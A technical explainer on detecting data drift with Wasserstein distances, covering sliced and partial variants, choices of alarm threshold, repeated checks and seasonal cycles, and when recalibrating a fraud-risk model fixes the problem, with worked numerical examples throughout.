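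Real data often have fewer effective dimensions than features. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves that the rate at which the error shrinks as the sample grows depends on this intrinsic dimension. If ten features vary smoothly with three underlying quantities, so that all cases lie on a three-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data instead of 1,024 times.

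The data need not fit such a pattern exactly. Suppose all cases fall into ten clusters of radius 0.01, in a space of diameter 1. Weed and Bach's result then limits the average W1 to 12√(10/n) for samples of up to 25,000 cases, however many features there are. At 25,000 cases the limit is 0.24. For larger samples, the spread within the clusters begins to matter and the slow rate can return. Weed and Bach also prove a similar result for data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

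### One feature at a time, or random projections

One way to avoid the problem is to compute W1 for each feature separately. Each distance then has the low noise floor of one-dimensional data, but it can miss a change in how the features are related. Suppose the service records payment size (0 for small, 1 for large) and account age (0 for new, 1 for old). At first, half of all requests are small payments from new accounts, (0, 0), and half are large payments from old accounts, (1, 1). Later, half are small payments from old accounts, (0, 1), and half are large payments from new accounts, (1, 0). Each feature is still 0 in half of all requests, so both separate distances are zero. W1 for the two features together is 1, because turning the first distribution into the second means changing one feature of every request. The later requests may also be much riskier.

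The sliced Wasserstein distance detects this change. It involves four steps:

1. Pick a random direction, which assigns a weight to each feature.
2. Reduce every case to one number, the weighted sum of its features.
3. Compute W1 between the two sets of numbers by sorting.
4. Repeat with other directions and average the results.

In the example, the average over all directions is 0.37. The max-sliced distance, which takes the largest value, is 0.71. *Central limit theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein distance* (2022) shows that the sampling error of the sliced distance falls as 1/√n, as it does for a single feature.

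Averaging over directions shrinks the sliced distance when drift is confined to one feature. If one of ten standardised features rises by 0.1 in every case, the sliced distance is only about 0.026, and with 100 features it is 0.008. The noise floor is still roughly that of a single feature, so this drift is easier to detect by monitoring each feature separately. The max-sliced distance is the full 0.1, but computing it requires finding the direction in which the drift is largest. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) points out that a popular search procedure is not guaranteed to find that direction.

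Estimating the sliced distance from random directions adds further error. In the example with payments and accounts, an average over 100 directions typically differs from 0.37 by about 0.02. Using the same directions for every window prevents this error from looking like drift. The sliced distance can't replace W1 in the bound on expected loss, because it is smaller than W1. In this example, the bound allows expected loss to change by up to L, but substituting the sliced distance would lower that limit to 0.37L.

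### Smoothing and embeddings

Sinkhorn's method keeps all the features but adds a penalty to the transport cost it minimises. The penalty is ε times the KL divergence between the transport plan and a plan that pairs cases at random. It spreads mass over many routes, and a computer can find the best plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. The spreading also means that the cost between a distribution and itself isn't zero. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself.

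For a fixed ε, the sampling error falls as 1/√n in any dimension, but del Barrio and colleagues explain that the constant multiplying this rate grows as ε shrinks. For smooth costs such as squared distance, the best general bound they cite on the constant grows as ε^(−d/2). With ten features (d = 10), halving ε multiplies this bound by 32, so keeping the same error bound takes 32² = 1,024 times as much data. The smoothing therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality only if the operator accepts a result that differs from W1. With a very large ε, the method stops matching cases and instead behaves like MMD.

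For images or text, operators usually compare embeddings from a pretrained network, such as the 2,048 numbers per image in *TRACE*. The distance then can't detect changes in anything the network discards. If the network gives the same output for a sharp and a slightly blurred photograph, slight blur won't trigger an alarm.

Anjidani and colleagues justify using embeddings by assuming that the network is bi-Lipschitz, meaning it neither stretches nor shrinks any distance by more than a fixed factor. They multiply the distance between embeddings by a scale factor, which they set to 1 by default for normalised features. The assumption can't hold for all possible images, because a continuous map from many thousands of pixel values to 2,048 numbers must give some different images the same output. It may hold for the images that occur in practice, but even then the embeddings alone don't determine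 the right scale factor.

An embedding may still have too many dimensions for an accurate estimate. *TRACE* gives a bound that includes a sampling error proportional to (log(4/δ)/n)^(1/d), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Anjidani and colleagues treat this term as vanishing, but with d = 2,048 dimensions, n = 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the expression equals 0.996, so the sample reduces the term by less than half a percent. The estimate could be accurate only if the data had a low intrinsic dimension.

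### Windows that cover only part of the reference

A window of recent data should sometimes differ from the reference sample. For example, a camera's reference sample may cover day and night, while an hour of recent images covers only one. In *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021), Viehmann reports that standard tests often reject the hypothesis of no change, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁰, when a person would see no relevant drift.

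The partial Wasserstein distance compares the window with only the most similar part of the reference. The operator chooses the fraction α of the reference to match and gives the window's cases a total weight of α. An artificial point, farther away than any real case, takes up the remaining 1 − α of the reference. The partial distance is the average distance between the window's cases and the reference cases they are matched to. If half of the reference scores are 0.1 and half are 0.9, and every score in the window is 0.9, the full W1 is 0.4 but the partial distance with α = 0.5 is zero.

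This tolerance can hide real drift. For example, the share of fraud might double from 10% to 20% while fraudulent requests look the same as before. With α = 0.5, the window's fraudulent cases only have to be matched to fraudulent cases with a weight of 0.10 in the reference. The reference contains exactly that much, so the partial distance is zero. The method therefore suits cases where a changing mix is harmless, which is rarely true of fraud.

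Viehmann tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object, comparing windows of 50 images with 1,000 reference images. Some windows contained all ten kinds and others only one. Viehmann simulated drift by blurring the images, and the standard blur reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 85.6%. The full Wasserstein distance gave many false alarms on sharp images of a single kind. The partial distance mostly avoided these but often missed the blur, especially a weaker one that reduced accuracy to 91.1%. The partial distance did worse with windows of 20 images and better with windows of 100. MMD detected blur more reliably than either Wasserstein distance, and a partial version of MMD also worked on windows of a single kind. The comparison covers only one dataset and one kind of corruption, but it is a reason to try MMD before W1 on image embeddings.

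### Feature scales and the distance between cases

A distance over several features depends on their units. If one feature is a payment in euros and another is account age in years, a difference of 100 euros counts as much as a difference of 100 years, so W1 mostly reflects payments. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the reference sample. Later windows need the same divisors and, if the features are also centred, the same reference means. If the operator standardised each window by its own mean and standard deviation, every window would have a mean of 0, and a shift in the average payment would disappear.

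Standardising gives rare features great weight. Suppose a warning flag appears in 1 of 10,000 reference requests, so its standard deviation is about 0.01. After dividing by this, a request with the flag is 100 units away from one without it. If the flag later appears in 1% of requests, the change adds 0.99 to the distance, about as much as if every payment had moved by one standard deviation. A fraud team may want this weighting, but it should choose it deliberately.

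The operator also has to choose how to combine differences across features. If all ten features of a case shift by 0.1, the case moves 0.1 when only the largest difference is counted, 0.32 when straight-line distance is used, and 1.0 when the differences are added. If only one feature shifts by 0.1, all three methods give 0.1. Adding is therefore the most sensitive to small changes spread over many features. The Lipschitz constant L has to be measured with the same distance. Multiplying every feature by 100 multiplies W1 by 100 and divides L by 100, so the bound on expected loss doesn't change, but a trigger threshold set on the old scale becomes useless.

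### Window length

A longer window lowers the noise floor but delays detection. If the service receives 200 requests a day, has a very large reference sample, and produces roughly uniform scores, the noise floor is 0.022 for a one-day window and 0.007 for a ten-day window. A trigger threshold of twice the noise floor, chosen here for illustration, would be 0.044 for the one-day window and 0.014 for the ten-day window.

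If all scores suddenly rise by 0.05, the one-day window typically crosses its threshold on the first day. The ten-day window at first contains mostly old requests. After k days, k/10 of its requests are new and W1 is k/10 of its final value, so W1 reaches 0.015 and crosses the threshold on the third day. If the scores rise by only 0.02, the one-day window usually misses the change, while the ten-day window detects it after about a week. An operator can run both windows but will get more false alarms. When the scores keep drifting, a long window also mixes cases from different distributions, so the best length depends on the drift rate.

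### Computing cost

Computing W1 for risk scores takes little more than sorting them, which is fast even for millions of cases. The sliced distance with 100 directions takes about 100 times as long. An exact calculation with several features requires the distance between every reference case and every new case, so two samples of 20,000 involve 400 million distances. The running time of standard exact solvers grows roughly with the cube of the sample size. Sinkhorn's method uses the same table of distances but only makes repeated passes through it, and a smaller ε requires more passes. It isn't always faster, and Viehmann found that the plain version converged too slowly on the partial problem.

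With 1,000 reference images and windows of 50, Viehmann computed either Wasserstein distance in less than 0.14 seconds and an exact version of partial MMD in about 2.5 seconds. At 0.14 seconds per evaluation, measuring the noise floor by resampling 1,000 times would take over two minutes. But Viehmann draws these samples only from the reference, so the operator can do the resampling once, before deployment, and reuse the result for every window of the same size.

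## How is the alarm threshold set?

The alarm threshold should be higher than the distances produced by chance and lower than those produced by harmful drift. The four main methods are to pick a fixed number, use a multiple of the distance between training and validation cases, take a percentile of the distances between drift-free samples, or work backwards from the largest acceptable rise in expected loss. Only the percentile method gives a known false alarm rate, and only the last method accounts for harm. With small windows, no threshold can both stay above chance distances and catch harmful drift. Frequent checks and seasonal cycles cause more false alarms with any method.

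### A fixed number

The simplest threshold is one number for every feature and every window. *Customize Data Drift*, in the documentation for Evidently AI's monitoring tool, describes the defaults for numerical features. With more than 1,000 cases, the tool divides W1 by the standard deviation and reports drift at 0.1 or above. With fewer cases, it uses a KS test at the 5% level.

A threshold of 0.1 reflects a judgement that a change of 0.1 standard deviations "is something you want to notice" (Evidently AI, *Which test is the best?*, 2022). In that article's experiments, the KS test detected a shift of only 0.5% of a feature's mean once the samples exceeded 100,000 cases. A fixed distance threshold avoids this oversensitivity because it represents the same size of change however large the samples are.

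Evidently AI chooses between the two methods by the size of the reference sample, which gives no protection against small windows, and the window may be much smaller than the reference sample. With 1,001 reference cases, a window of 200 and normally distributed values, the noise floor is about 0.10 standard deviations, so roughly two in five windows would raise an alarm without drift. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the noise floor is 0.006.

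Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide changes in how often rare cases occur. Suppose 99% of requests score 0.01 and 1% score 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.089, almost all of it due to the few high scores, so a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.0089 on the probability scale. If more requests move from 0.01 to 0.9, W1 reaches this threshold only when the share of high-risk requests has doubled to 2%.

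*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* shows that the same fixed threshold can behave differently in two settings. The researchers, most of them at the Turkish e-commerce company Trendyol, set the alarm threshold at a sliced Wasserstein distance of 0.05. In 60 comparisons of small images with no shift, this threshold gave false alarms 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size.

They then applied the threshold to 137.5 million rows from a table that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. They divided the rows into 50 consecutive windows of about 2.75 million and compared each window with the same 100,000 reference rows. The comparison used 11 values per row, including an artificial yes-or-no label added because the table contained no real outcomes. From the thirtieth window on, they simulated drift by changing the rule that produced the label. Strong drift altered 5% to 10% of all labels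 in a run, and weak drift altered less than 0.6%.

With strong drift, the threshold flagged 82.7% of the affected windows and gave false alarms in about 10% of the others. With weak drift, it flagged 10% to 17% of affected windows and 8% to 10% of unaffected ones, and the Wasserstein distance had almost no correlation with the amount of drift. These figures are rough because each scenario was run once and had at most 21 affected windows. For sudden strong drift, the threshold flagged 20 of 21, which is consistent with a true rate of 77% to 99%.

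The false alarms at this scale probably have a different cause from those on images. Chance would produce a sliced distance of only about 0.004 between samples of 100,000 and 2.75 million independent rows with roughly normal values, so a distance above 0.05 suggests a real difference between the samples. The researchers traced one such case to a window in which product collections were on average 19% larger than in the reference, and a better estimate of the noise floor would not have prevented that alarm.

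### A ratio to the training-validation distance

DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, derives the threshold from the data. It computes W1 between the training cases and the new cases, then divides it by W1 between the training cases and a validation set from the same distribution, which estimates the noise floor. By default, it reports drift if this ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature. The units cancel in the ratio, so the same threshold can be used for features measured in euros or years.

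The baseline is unreliable because it is estimated from a single comparison. Suppose the training set is very large, the validation set and the window are the same size, and the feature is uniformly distributed. Without drift, the distances from the training set to the validation set and to the window are then independent draws from the same distribution, and the second is more than 1.4 times the first in over a quarter of cases. The baseline stays fixed after the first comparison, so one that happens to be low will cause false alarms for as long as it remains in use.

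The sizes of the validation set and the window also matter. If the validation set has 1,000 cases, the window has 200, and the training set is very large, the window's distance without drift averages 2.2 times the baseline, well above the threshold. A validation set much smaller than the window hides drift instead.

DataEval's example has 200 training cases, 100 validation cases and 50 new cases, each with 64 features. The new cases are all zeros, so the alarm is justified. But if they came from the same distribution as the training cases, their average distance would still be about 1.3 times the baseline, and at least one of the 64 ratios would almost certainly exceed 1.4.

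The threshold is close to zero when samples are very large. With uniformly distributed scores and 20,000 cases in each sample, the baseline is about 0.003 and the threshold about 0.004, so a rise of 0.01 in every score triggers an alarm even if the change has no practical consequences.

### A percentile of drift-free distances

Repeating the drift-free comparison many times shows how often chance produces a distance of a given size. The procedure has four steps:

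1. From a pool of cases without drift, draw one sample as large as the reference sample and another as large as the deployment window.
2. Compute W1 between them.
3. Repeat this, for instance 1,000 times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the results as the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, or the 99th percentile for 1%.

For uniform scores, the 95th percentile is about 0.058 with 200 cases in each sample and 0.018 with 2,000.

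A common alternative is a permutation test, which pools the reference cases and the new cases and splits them at random. Viehmann avoids this because, if the window has drifted, the test compares it with a mixture of old and new cases rather than with the reference distribution. Viehmann's experiments suggest that drawing from the reference alone makes detection more reliable, although it requires extra reference cases to stand in for the window.

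The percentile method assumes that each drift-free window is like a random draw from the pool. It also doesn't measure whether drift is harmful, because the threshold keeps falling as the samples grow.

Some monitoring tools compare whole periods instead of resampling single cases. NannyML computes W1 between the reference data and each chunk of new data, as described in its *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*. Its standard-deviation threshold is, by default, three standard deviations above the mean of a set of these distances, and DataEval uses the same rule when it divides data into chunks. If the distances were normally distributed, about one in 740 would exceed the threshold. When there is no drift, however, W1 has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and for uniform scores more than one in 100 distances exceed the threshold.

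The drift-free chunks should not come from the reference sample. If the reference consists of ten chunks, comparing each one with the whole makes the distances about 10% too small, because each chunk is partly compared with itself.

A limit calculated from a short history is less certain. In an example from the documentation of WhyLabs, another monitoring service, the mean and standard deviation come from the last seven days' distances. Even if daily distances are independent and normally distributed, about 1.5% of new ones would exceed a limit set three standard deviations above the mean, which is five or six false alarms a year with daily checks. Drift also raises the limit once it enters the seven-day history. If six daily distances are 0.01 and the seventh is 0.05, the new limit is about 0.06, so a second day at 0.05 raises no alarm.

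The Trendyol researchers had only 29 windows from before the drift when they calibrated a second detector, based on MMD. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the MMD values in those windows. With so few values, this percentile depends almost entirely on the largest, which came from the window with the unusual collections, where MMD was about 20 times its average. The detector caught 80.4% of strongly drifted windows and none of the weakly drifted ones, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. But *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* points out that some of the windows used to measure the false-alarm rate had also been used to set the threshold. Even if all windows come from the same distribution, a new one has a 1 in 30 chance of exceeding the largest of 29, so 29 windows can't establish a false-alarm rate of 1%.

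### Matching the size of the window

Resampling gives the wrong threshold if the samples have the wrong sizes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data for AI agents built on language models. Its detector turns each agent's written reasoning into an embedding, averages the embeddings, and measures the cosine distance between the validation and production averages. The detector doesn't use W1, but the same error can occur with any distance.

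For the most important agents, the detector compared 500 validation cases with 100 production cases. A common shortcut for setting the threshold is to split the validation cases into halves of 250 and compare them. With a threshold set this way for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector raised an alarm about 90% of the time when there was no drift.

Sampling variance is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the sample sizes. This sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in production, and the average drift-free distance between embeddings grows in proportion, by 50%. Because the embeddings have 128 dimensions, this distance varies little around its average, so the increase puts nearly all drift-free readings above a threshold set from the halves. W1 between risk scores varies much more, and its average grows only with the square root of the sum, by about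 22%. For uniform scores, setting the threshold from the halves would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 12%.

A small validation set makes the alarm threshold too high. With 50 validation cases and 100 production cases, splitting the validation set in half gave a threshold of 0.126, when the correct value was about 0.052. As a result, one agent with large simulated drift received only a mild warning.

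Narayanan and Nagaraj correct the error by drawing samples of 500 and 100 cases from the validation set, with replacement, 1,000 times. All ten agents without drift stayed below the new thresholds, and all seven with drift exceeded them at least threefold. This check is useful, but ten drift-free readings are too few to confirm a 5% false-alarm rate, and the simulated drift was large.

Drawing with replacement makes the threshold too low for W1 over many features, although it works for averages and single risk scores. If one sample contains 500 draws from a pool of 500, each case in a second sample from that pool has a 63% chance of having an exact copy in the first, at distance zero. Real new cases have no such copies, so the two samples should not share any cases.

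### A budget for expected loss

The fourth method sets the threshold from B, the largest rise in expected loss the operator can accept. Since the expected loss can change by at most L times W1, the threshold is B/L. For example, if B = 0.05 and L = 2, the threshold is 0.025. The guarantee that the loss rises by no more than B below this threshold applies to the true distance and depends on the same conditions as the bound.

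For uniform scores with 200 cases in each sample, the noise floor of 0.031 is above the threshold, and roughly 60% of drift-free windows would raise an alarm. With 2,000 cases in each sample, the noise floor falls to 0.010, and fewer than 1% of drift-free windows would raise one.

The service therefore has to enlarge its samples or raise its budget. To keep the threshold at 0.025 with 5% false alarms, it needs about 1,100 cases in each sample. At 200 requests a day, collecting the window takes five or six days. With daily windows of 200, the threshold has to rise to 0.058 and the budget to 0.12. A very large reference sample would lower that budget only to about 0.08.

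Using 1,100 cases limits false alarms but not missed drift. If the true distance equals the threshold of 0.025, the system misses the drift nearly half the time because the measured distance falls below the threshold. Catching this drift 95% of the time requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms unless the samples are also larger. If all scores rise by 0.025, keeping both error rates at 5% requires about 3,600 cases in each sample and a threshold of 0.014.

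The result depends heavily on L. If the operator can only establish that L is at most 20, the threshold drops to 0.0025, and keeping false alarms to 5% requires about 110,000 cases in each sample, a hundred times as many as before. Underestimating L is worse, because the threshold is then too high to catch some drift that exceeds the budget, and the operator can't detect the mistake from the scores.

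The budget and the percentile work best together. An operator can compute both before deployment. If the percentile is higher than B/L, the window is too small for the budget. If the percentile is much lower, any threshold between it and B/L gives few false alarms and stays within the budget.

### Several features

A service that monitors each feature separately runs many tests at once. With 64 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one feature raises an alarm in 96% of drift-free windows. Seldon describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of features, so each of the 64 features is tested at a 0.08% rate. The false discovery rate correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the features flagged as drifting.

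Both corrections become too strict when features move together. If all 64 features were copies of one another, the Bonferroni correction would reduce the overall false-alarm rate to 0.08% instead of 5%, and the detector would miss drift it could have caught. Resampling can account for these relations if the operator draws whole cases. In each round, the operator divides every feature's distance by that feature's usual chance distance and records the largest result. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima gives 5% false alarms overall, however closely the features are related.

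Evidently AI suggests raising an alarm when a set share of features drift, for example 50%. This rule tolerates a few false alarms on individual features, but at 50% it misses a fraud pattern that changes four features out of ten. Evidently's tests also ignore empty values by default, so detecting a feature that has disappeared from most requests requires a separate check.

No threshold can compensate for an unsuitable feature. The Trendyol researchers also ran a KS test on every column with a Bonferroni correction, and it raised an alarm in every window, with or without drift. They attribute this to two columns of identifiers. The test used only the first rows of the reference table and of each window, so the identifiers always differed. Their KS statistic was about 0.20, while the simulated drift produced only 0.06 in the label. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* recommends drawing both samples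 in the same way or leaving such columns out.

### Repeated checks

False alarms also accumulate over time. If there is no drift and the windows are independent, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Viehmann notes that some monitors test several hundred times a day, so even a 1% rate would mean several false alarms a day.

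The average time between false alarms is often easier to work with than the false-alarm rate. If the checks are independent, the average number of checks from one false alarm to the next is one divided by that rate. The table gives thresholds for weekly checks of uniform scores.

| False-alarm rate per check | Average time between false alarms | Threshold with 200 cases in each sample | Threshold with 2,000 cases in each sample |
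|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 weeks | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 1.9% | 1 year | 0.069 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 19 years | 0.095 | 0.030 |

The threshold in the last row reduces the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but real changes take longer to detect. Suppose all scores rise by 0.07 and the service compares 200 cases a week with 200 reference cases. A threshold of 0.058 detects the change in about two-thirds of windows, so the average wait is around a week and a half. A threshold of 0.095 detects it in only about one window in five, so the average wait is about five weeks.

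Very low false-alarm rates are hard to calibrate because, with 1,000 resampled distances, the 99.9th percentile depends on the largest one or two. Viehmann fits a shifted gamma distribution to the resampled distances and reads the rate from its tail. This can estimate very low rates, but the estimates are accurate only if the gamma distribution fits the far tail, where there are too few resampled distances to check.

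Using two thresholds can make false alarms less disruptive. When the distance exceeds the ordinary threshold, Narayanan and Nagaraj only ask for human review. They take the agent offline if the distance exceeds 1.5 times that threshold or the warning persists. For W1 between uniform scores, multiplying a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate by 1.5 lowers the rate to about 0.3%, or one false alarm in roughly seven years of weekly checks.

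These calculations assume independent checks, but all windows share one reference sample. If the reference sample has 200 cases and each window has 2,000, most of the distance that arises by chance comes from the reference sample and is the same every week. A threshold with an average false-alarm rate of 5% may then give one operator repeated false alarms and most others none. A larger reference sample reduces this problem, as does testing the threshold on several drift-free windows before deployment.

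Overlapping windows also make the checks dependent on one another. If the service checks a ten-day window every day, consecutive windows share 90% of their cases, and one unusual day can cause alarms for more than a week. The share of checks that raise an alarm may still be 5%, but the alarms come in clusters, and the time between clusters is longer than 20 checks.

Seldon provides detectors that check for drift after every new case, so consecutive windows overlap almost completely. The operator specifies the expected run-time, which is the average number of steps before a false alarm. The software then simulates many drift-free sequences from the reference data and adjusts the thresholds until the average run has the desired length. The simulated windows overlap just as they do in real monitoring, so the method does not assume that checks are independent. Seldon's example uses MMD, but the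 same approach works with W1.

The method ideally needs about ten times as many reference cases as the expected run-time, which is the average number of requests between false alarms. A service that gets 200 requests a day and wants one false alarm a year has a run-time of 73,000 requests, so it needs about 730,000 reference cases, or ten years of requests. If it accepts one false alarm a month, 60,000 cases are enough, but these still span ten months and may contain drift.

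### Daily and seasonal cycles

Resampling single cases from a long period loses their order in time. A simulated window then mixes cases from weekdays and weekends, while a real one-day window has cases from only one or the other.

For example, suppose scores are 0.07 higher on weekends than on weekdays and the reference sample covers whole weeks. A weekend window is then 0.05 from the reference and a weekday window is 0.02 from it, even though nothing has changed from one week to the next. With 2,000 uniform scores in each sample, resampling gives a 5% threshold of 0.018, so most windows raise an alarm. Larger windows from the same day make this worse because they lower the threshold without changing the distances.

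Setting the threshold from distances observed in normal operation avoids these alarms but, as Viehmann warns, can hide real changes. A threshold high enough to avoid alarms on weekends, above 0.05, is more than twice the normal weekday distance and may miss drift that begins on a Monday.

The service can remove most of the problem by using windows that cover a full week or by comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. Full-week windows make it wait longer for each result. Comparing Saturdays only with Saturdays divides the reference data into smaller groups, which raises the noise floor.

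Cases can remain dependent even after this adjustment, since one busy week often follows another. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that resampling single cases can then make the threshold too low, and suggest a block bootstrap, which draws whole stretches of consecutive cases. The blocks must be long enough to contain the dependence, and a year of data provides only 52 weekly blocks, too few to estimate a 99th percentile reliably. A year also includes only one December, so a monitor can't distinguish a change that returns every December from one that is new.

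## When does recalibration repair the model?

Recalibration repairs a model that still ranks cases well but assigns them the wrong probabilities. It requires enough recent outcomes to estimate the error, and those outcomes must come from cases like the ones the model will score next. A model that no longer separates risky cases from safe ones needs retraining.

An operator can't choose the right repair from a W1 alarm alone. If every score rises by 0.1, W1 is 0.1 whether the true probabilities of fraud have also risen by 0.1 or stayed the same. In the first case a calibrated model remains calibrated and needs no repair, while in the second every score is 0.1 too high. An alarm is therefore a better reason to collect outcomes than to change the scores immediately.

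### The part of the loss that recalibration can remove

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, start from a standard decomposition of the expected squared error. If r(s) is the true frequency of fraud among requests with score s, then

$$\mathbb{E}(s-Y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(r(s)) + \mathbb{E}(s-r(s))^2$$

The first term depends only on how common fraud is. The second, called sharpness, measures how much the fraud rate varies between scores. The third is the calibration error, which recalibration can reduce to zero by replacing s with r(s). Recalibration can't increase sharpness, because it uses no information about a request except its score.

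In the earlier example, the model gives groups A and B the same score of 0.3, but their fraud rates are 0.1 and 0.5. After group A disappears, the expected squared error is 0.29, of which 0.25 is the variance of the outcome and 0.04 is calibration error. Mapping 0.3 to 0.5 removes the calibration error.

When the groups were the same size, the model was calibrated and its squared error was 0.21. A model that used group membership could have reached 0.17, but no recalibration could have, because every request had the same score.

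### Methods of recalibration

Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters. A common version has three steps:

1. Convert the score s of each recent request with a known outcome to log-odds, z = ln(s/(1 − s)).
2. Find the numbers a and b for which p = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))) gives the observed outcomes the highest probability.
3. Use p instead of s for new requests.

Changing b multiplies the odds of every score by the same factor, while changing a spreads the scores out or pulls them together. If the share of fraud doubles from 10% to 20% and fraudulent requests look the same as before, the odds of fraud rise by a factor of 2.25 for every request. Setting a = 1 and b = ln 2.25 corrects the scores exactly, turning a score of 0.25 into 0.43.

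Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single parameter, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which can correct an overconfident model. But a score of 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct for the doubling of fraud, after which 0.5 should become 0.69.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of fraud never falls as the score rises. It sorts recent cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher fraud rate. Suppose there are 100 requests at each of the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, containing 5, 20, 14 and 30 frauds. The fraud rate falls between 0.2 and 0.3, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 17%. Because it assumes so little, the method is sensitive to chance. If the 50 lowest-scoring requests all happen to be legitimate, their fitted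 probability is exactly 0.

Binning is simpler still: the operator groups the recent cases by score into bins of equal size and replaces each score with the fraud rate in its bin. More bins preserve more of the differences between scores but leave fewer labels in each bin. Sun and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best number of bins grows as n^(1/3) for n labels. With eight times as many labels, the best number of bins about doubles, and the upper bound on the sum of calibration error and lost sharpness falls to about a quarter. This result assumes that the true fraud rate rises with the score and doesn't jump too abruptly.

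A conformal method resets the cut-off for a decision without changing the scores. Suppose the goal is to send 90% of fraudulent requests to a reviewer. The service sets the cut-off at the 20th-lowest score among 200 recent frauds and reviews every request that scores at least that high. If new frauds come from the same distribution, the chance that one scores below the cut-off is at most 20/201, or just under 10%. This is an average over possible samples, and the miss rate for a particular sample typically differs from it by about 2 percentage points.

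After recalibrating, the operator should keep computing W1 from the original scores, or apply the recalibration map to the reference sample too. Otherwise, mapping every score of 0.3 to 0.5 produces a W1 of 0.2 and sets off another alarm.

### How many labels are enough

With 200 new labels from group B, the estimated fraud rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.035, so the recalibrated score will usually lie between 0.43 and 0.57. The estimation error adds only about 0.001 to the expected squared error, compared with the 0.04 that recalibration removes.

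Correcting a smaller error takes more labels. Suppose the true rate has moved only from 0.30 to 0.32. Recalibration then removes a calibration error of 0.0004, but estimating the new rate from 200 labels adds 0.0011 on average, so the operator would do better to leave the model alone. Recalibration reduces the error on average only with more than about 540 labels.

Rare outcomes further increase the number of labels needed. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, 200 labels contain two frauds on average. Estimating the fraud rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 frauds, or 10,000 labelled requests. If 10% of requests are fraudulent, the conformal method needs 2,000 labelled requests to find 200 frauds.

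Temperature and Platt scaling use all the labels to estimate one or two numbers, so a few hundred labels can be enough if frauds aren't rare. Binning with ten bins of 200 labels each requires 2,000. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) cites experiments in which isotonic regression matched or beat Platt scaling once it had more than about 1,000 labels, although that number varied between models.

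### When the ranking is wrong

Recalibrating with an increasing map from score to probability can't change the order of two cases. If a fraudulent request scores 0.2 and an honest one 0.6, the fraudulent request still has the lower score afterward. Isotonic regression can make the two scores equal but can't reverse their order.

In the earlier, extreme example, the model scores large payments 0.9 and small ones 0.1, but the true fraud rates have swapped. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 0.5, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.73 to 0.25. A decreasing map would lower it to 0.09, and Platt scaling finds that map if the software allows the coefficient a to be negative. The decreasing map works only because the order has reversed completely. If risky and safe requests have become mixed at every score, no function of the score can separate them.

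Recalibration did not improve how well the model ranked loans by risk in Rahman and Tabassum's data. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen loan that defaulted scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. The AUC averaged 0.608 for a model left unchanged from 2010 to 2018, and the average was the same when they recalibrated the model every year. Annual retraining raised it to 0.661.

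### Recalibration without fresh labels

Outcomes can take months to arrive, but the operator may be able to reuse old ones. Under covariate shift, the operator can recalibrate on old cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If the service records the group, it gives old cases from group A a weight of 0 and those from group B a weight of 2. The weighted fraud rate at a score of 0.3 is then 0.5. With 400 old cases, half from group B, the standard error is again 0.035.

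With many features, the right weights are less obvious. *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion* (Reygner and Touboul, 2020) finds the weights that bring the old inputs as close as possible to the new ones in Wasserstein distance. The method matches each new case to its nearest old case, then weights each old case by its number of matches. No other weighting gives a smaller distance, because each new case is already matched to the closest old case available. The remaining W1 is the average distance from a new case to its nearest old case.

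This remaining distance shows that some new cases have no counterpart among the old ones. Suppose 20% of requests come from a new app and lie at a distance of 2 from anything the old distribution could produce. Reygner and Touboul's result implies that the remaining distance can't fall below 0.4, however many old cases the service has stored. The old outcomes contain no direct evidence about these requests.

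The remaining distance depends only on inputs, so it can be small even when the old outcomes no longer apply. Suppose group A disappears at the same time as a new security check reduces the fraud rate in group B from 0.5 to 0.3. The original score of 0.3 is now right for every request, but reweighting would change it to 0.5.

Label shift, where the share of fraud changes but fraudulent and honest requests each look the same as before, needs a different correction. The service can estimate the new share of fraud, without new labels, from the share of requests that score above a cut-off. Suppose 80% of frauds and 10% of honest requests have always scored above it. If 24% of all requests now do, the share of fraud π satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 20%. If the old share was 10%, the odds of fraud at every score rise by a factor of 2.25.

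The calculation gives the wrong answer if honest customers have changed. The share above the cut-off would also reach 24% if fraud stayed at 10% and the proportion of honest requests above the cut-off rose from 10% to about 18%. The service would then raise its scores even though fraud hadn't increased.

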